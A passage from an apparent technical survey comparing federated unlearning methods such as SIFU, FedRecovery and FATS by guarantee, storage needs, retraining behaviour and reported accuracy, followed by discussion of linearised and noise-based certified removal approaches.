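The table compares the methods. Their accuracy figures come from different experiments, so the methods cannot be ranked directly. The figures for FedRecovery come from tests by Pan and colleagues.

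| Method | Guarantee | Loss needed for the proof | What must be stored | When training restarts | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIFU | (ε, δ), whole clients | Smooth, with a much weaker bound if not convex | Scores and one model per client | After every request, from an earlier model | Reached retraining's accuracy target in fewer rounds on uneven data |
| FedRecovery | (ε, δ), whole clients | Need not be convex | Past gradients, identifiable by client | Never | CIFAR-10, two classes per client: 45.4%, retraining 50.7% |
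| Certified decentralised unlearning | (ε, δ), records, with clients as a corollary | Strongly convex | Second derivatives or an approximation | Never, though one more round can help | CIFAR-10, α = 0.3, ring: 45.1%, retraining 51.7% |
| FATS | Exact, records and whole clients | Any for exactness, smooth for convergence | Participants, batches and models | Only if the deleted data was used, from that point | Similar to standard training on six datasets |
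| Zeroth-order unlearning | Exact, records only | Any for exactness | Seeds, numbers and lists of what was used | At the first affected step or rejected update | Competitive with other methods |

FATS has the strongest guarantee for removing a whole client from a deep network, but the operator has to choose it before training starts and accept that many clients may never contribute. SIFU and FedRecovery also have theorems for this case, but SIFU's experiments do not use the noise that its theorem requires for neural networks. All these methods use stored history, the remaining clients' data or both, so the impossibility theorems for procedures that use neither do not apply to them.

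Another approach simplifies the deep network. *Forgettable Federated Linear Learning with Certified Data Unlearning* (2023) starts from a pretrained network and treats its output as a linear function of small changes to the parameters. The usual losses are then convex, which makes certified removal of a client possible. The guarantee applies to the linear approximation that the clients train, not to a network trained in the ordinary way. Fraboni and colleagues consider the method's assumptions restrictive because the server needs its own data.

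Ren and colleagues describe certified methods for deep networks trained on pooled data, which may also be options for federated unlearning. These methods add noise during further training on the remaining data, so that the noise gradually masks the difference between two starting models. Some of them avoid restrictive smoothness assumptions. In a federation, the remaining clients would still need to take part, and each noisy step could make the model less accurate.
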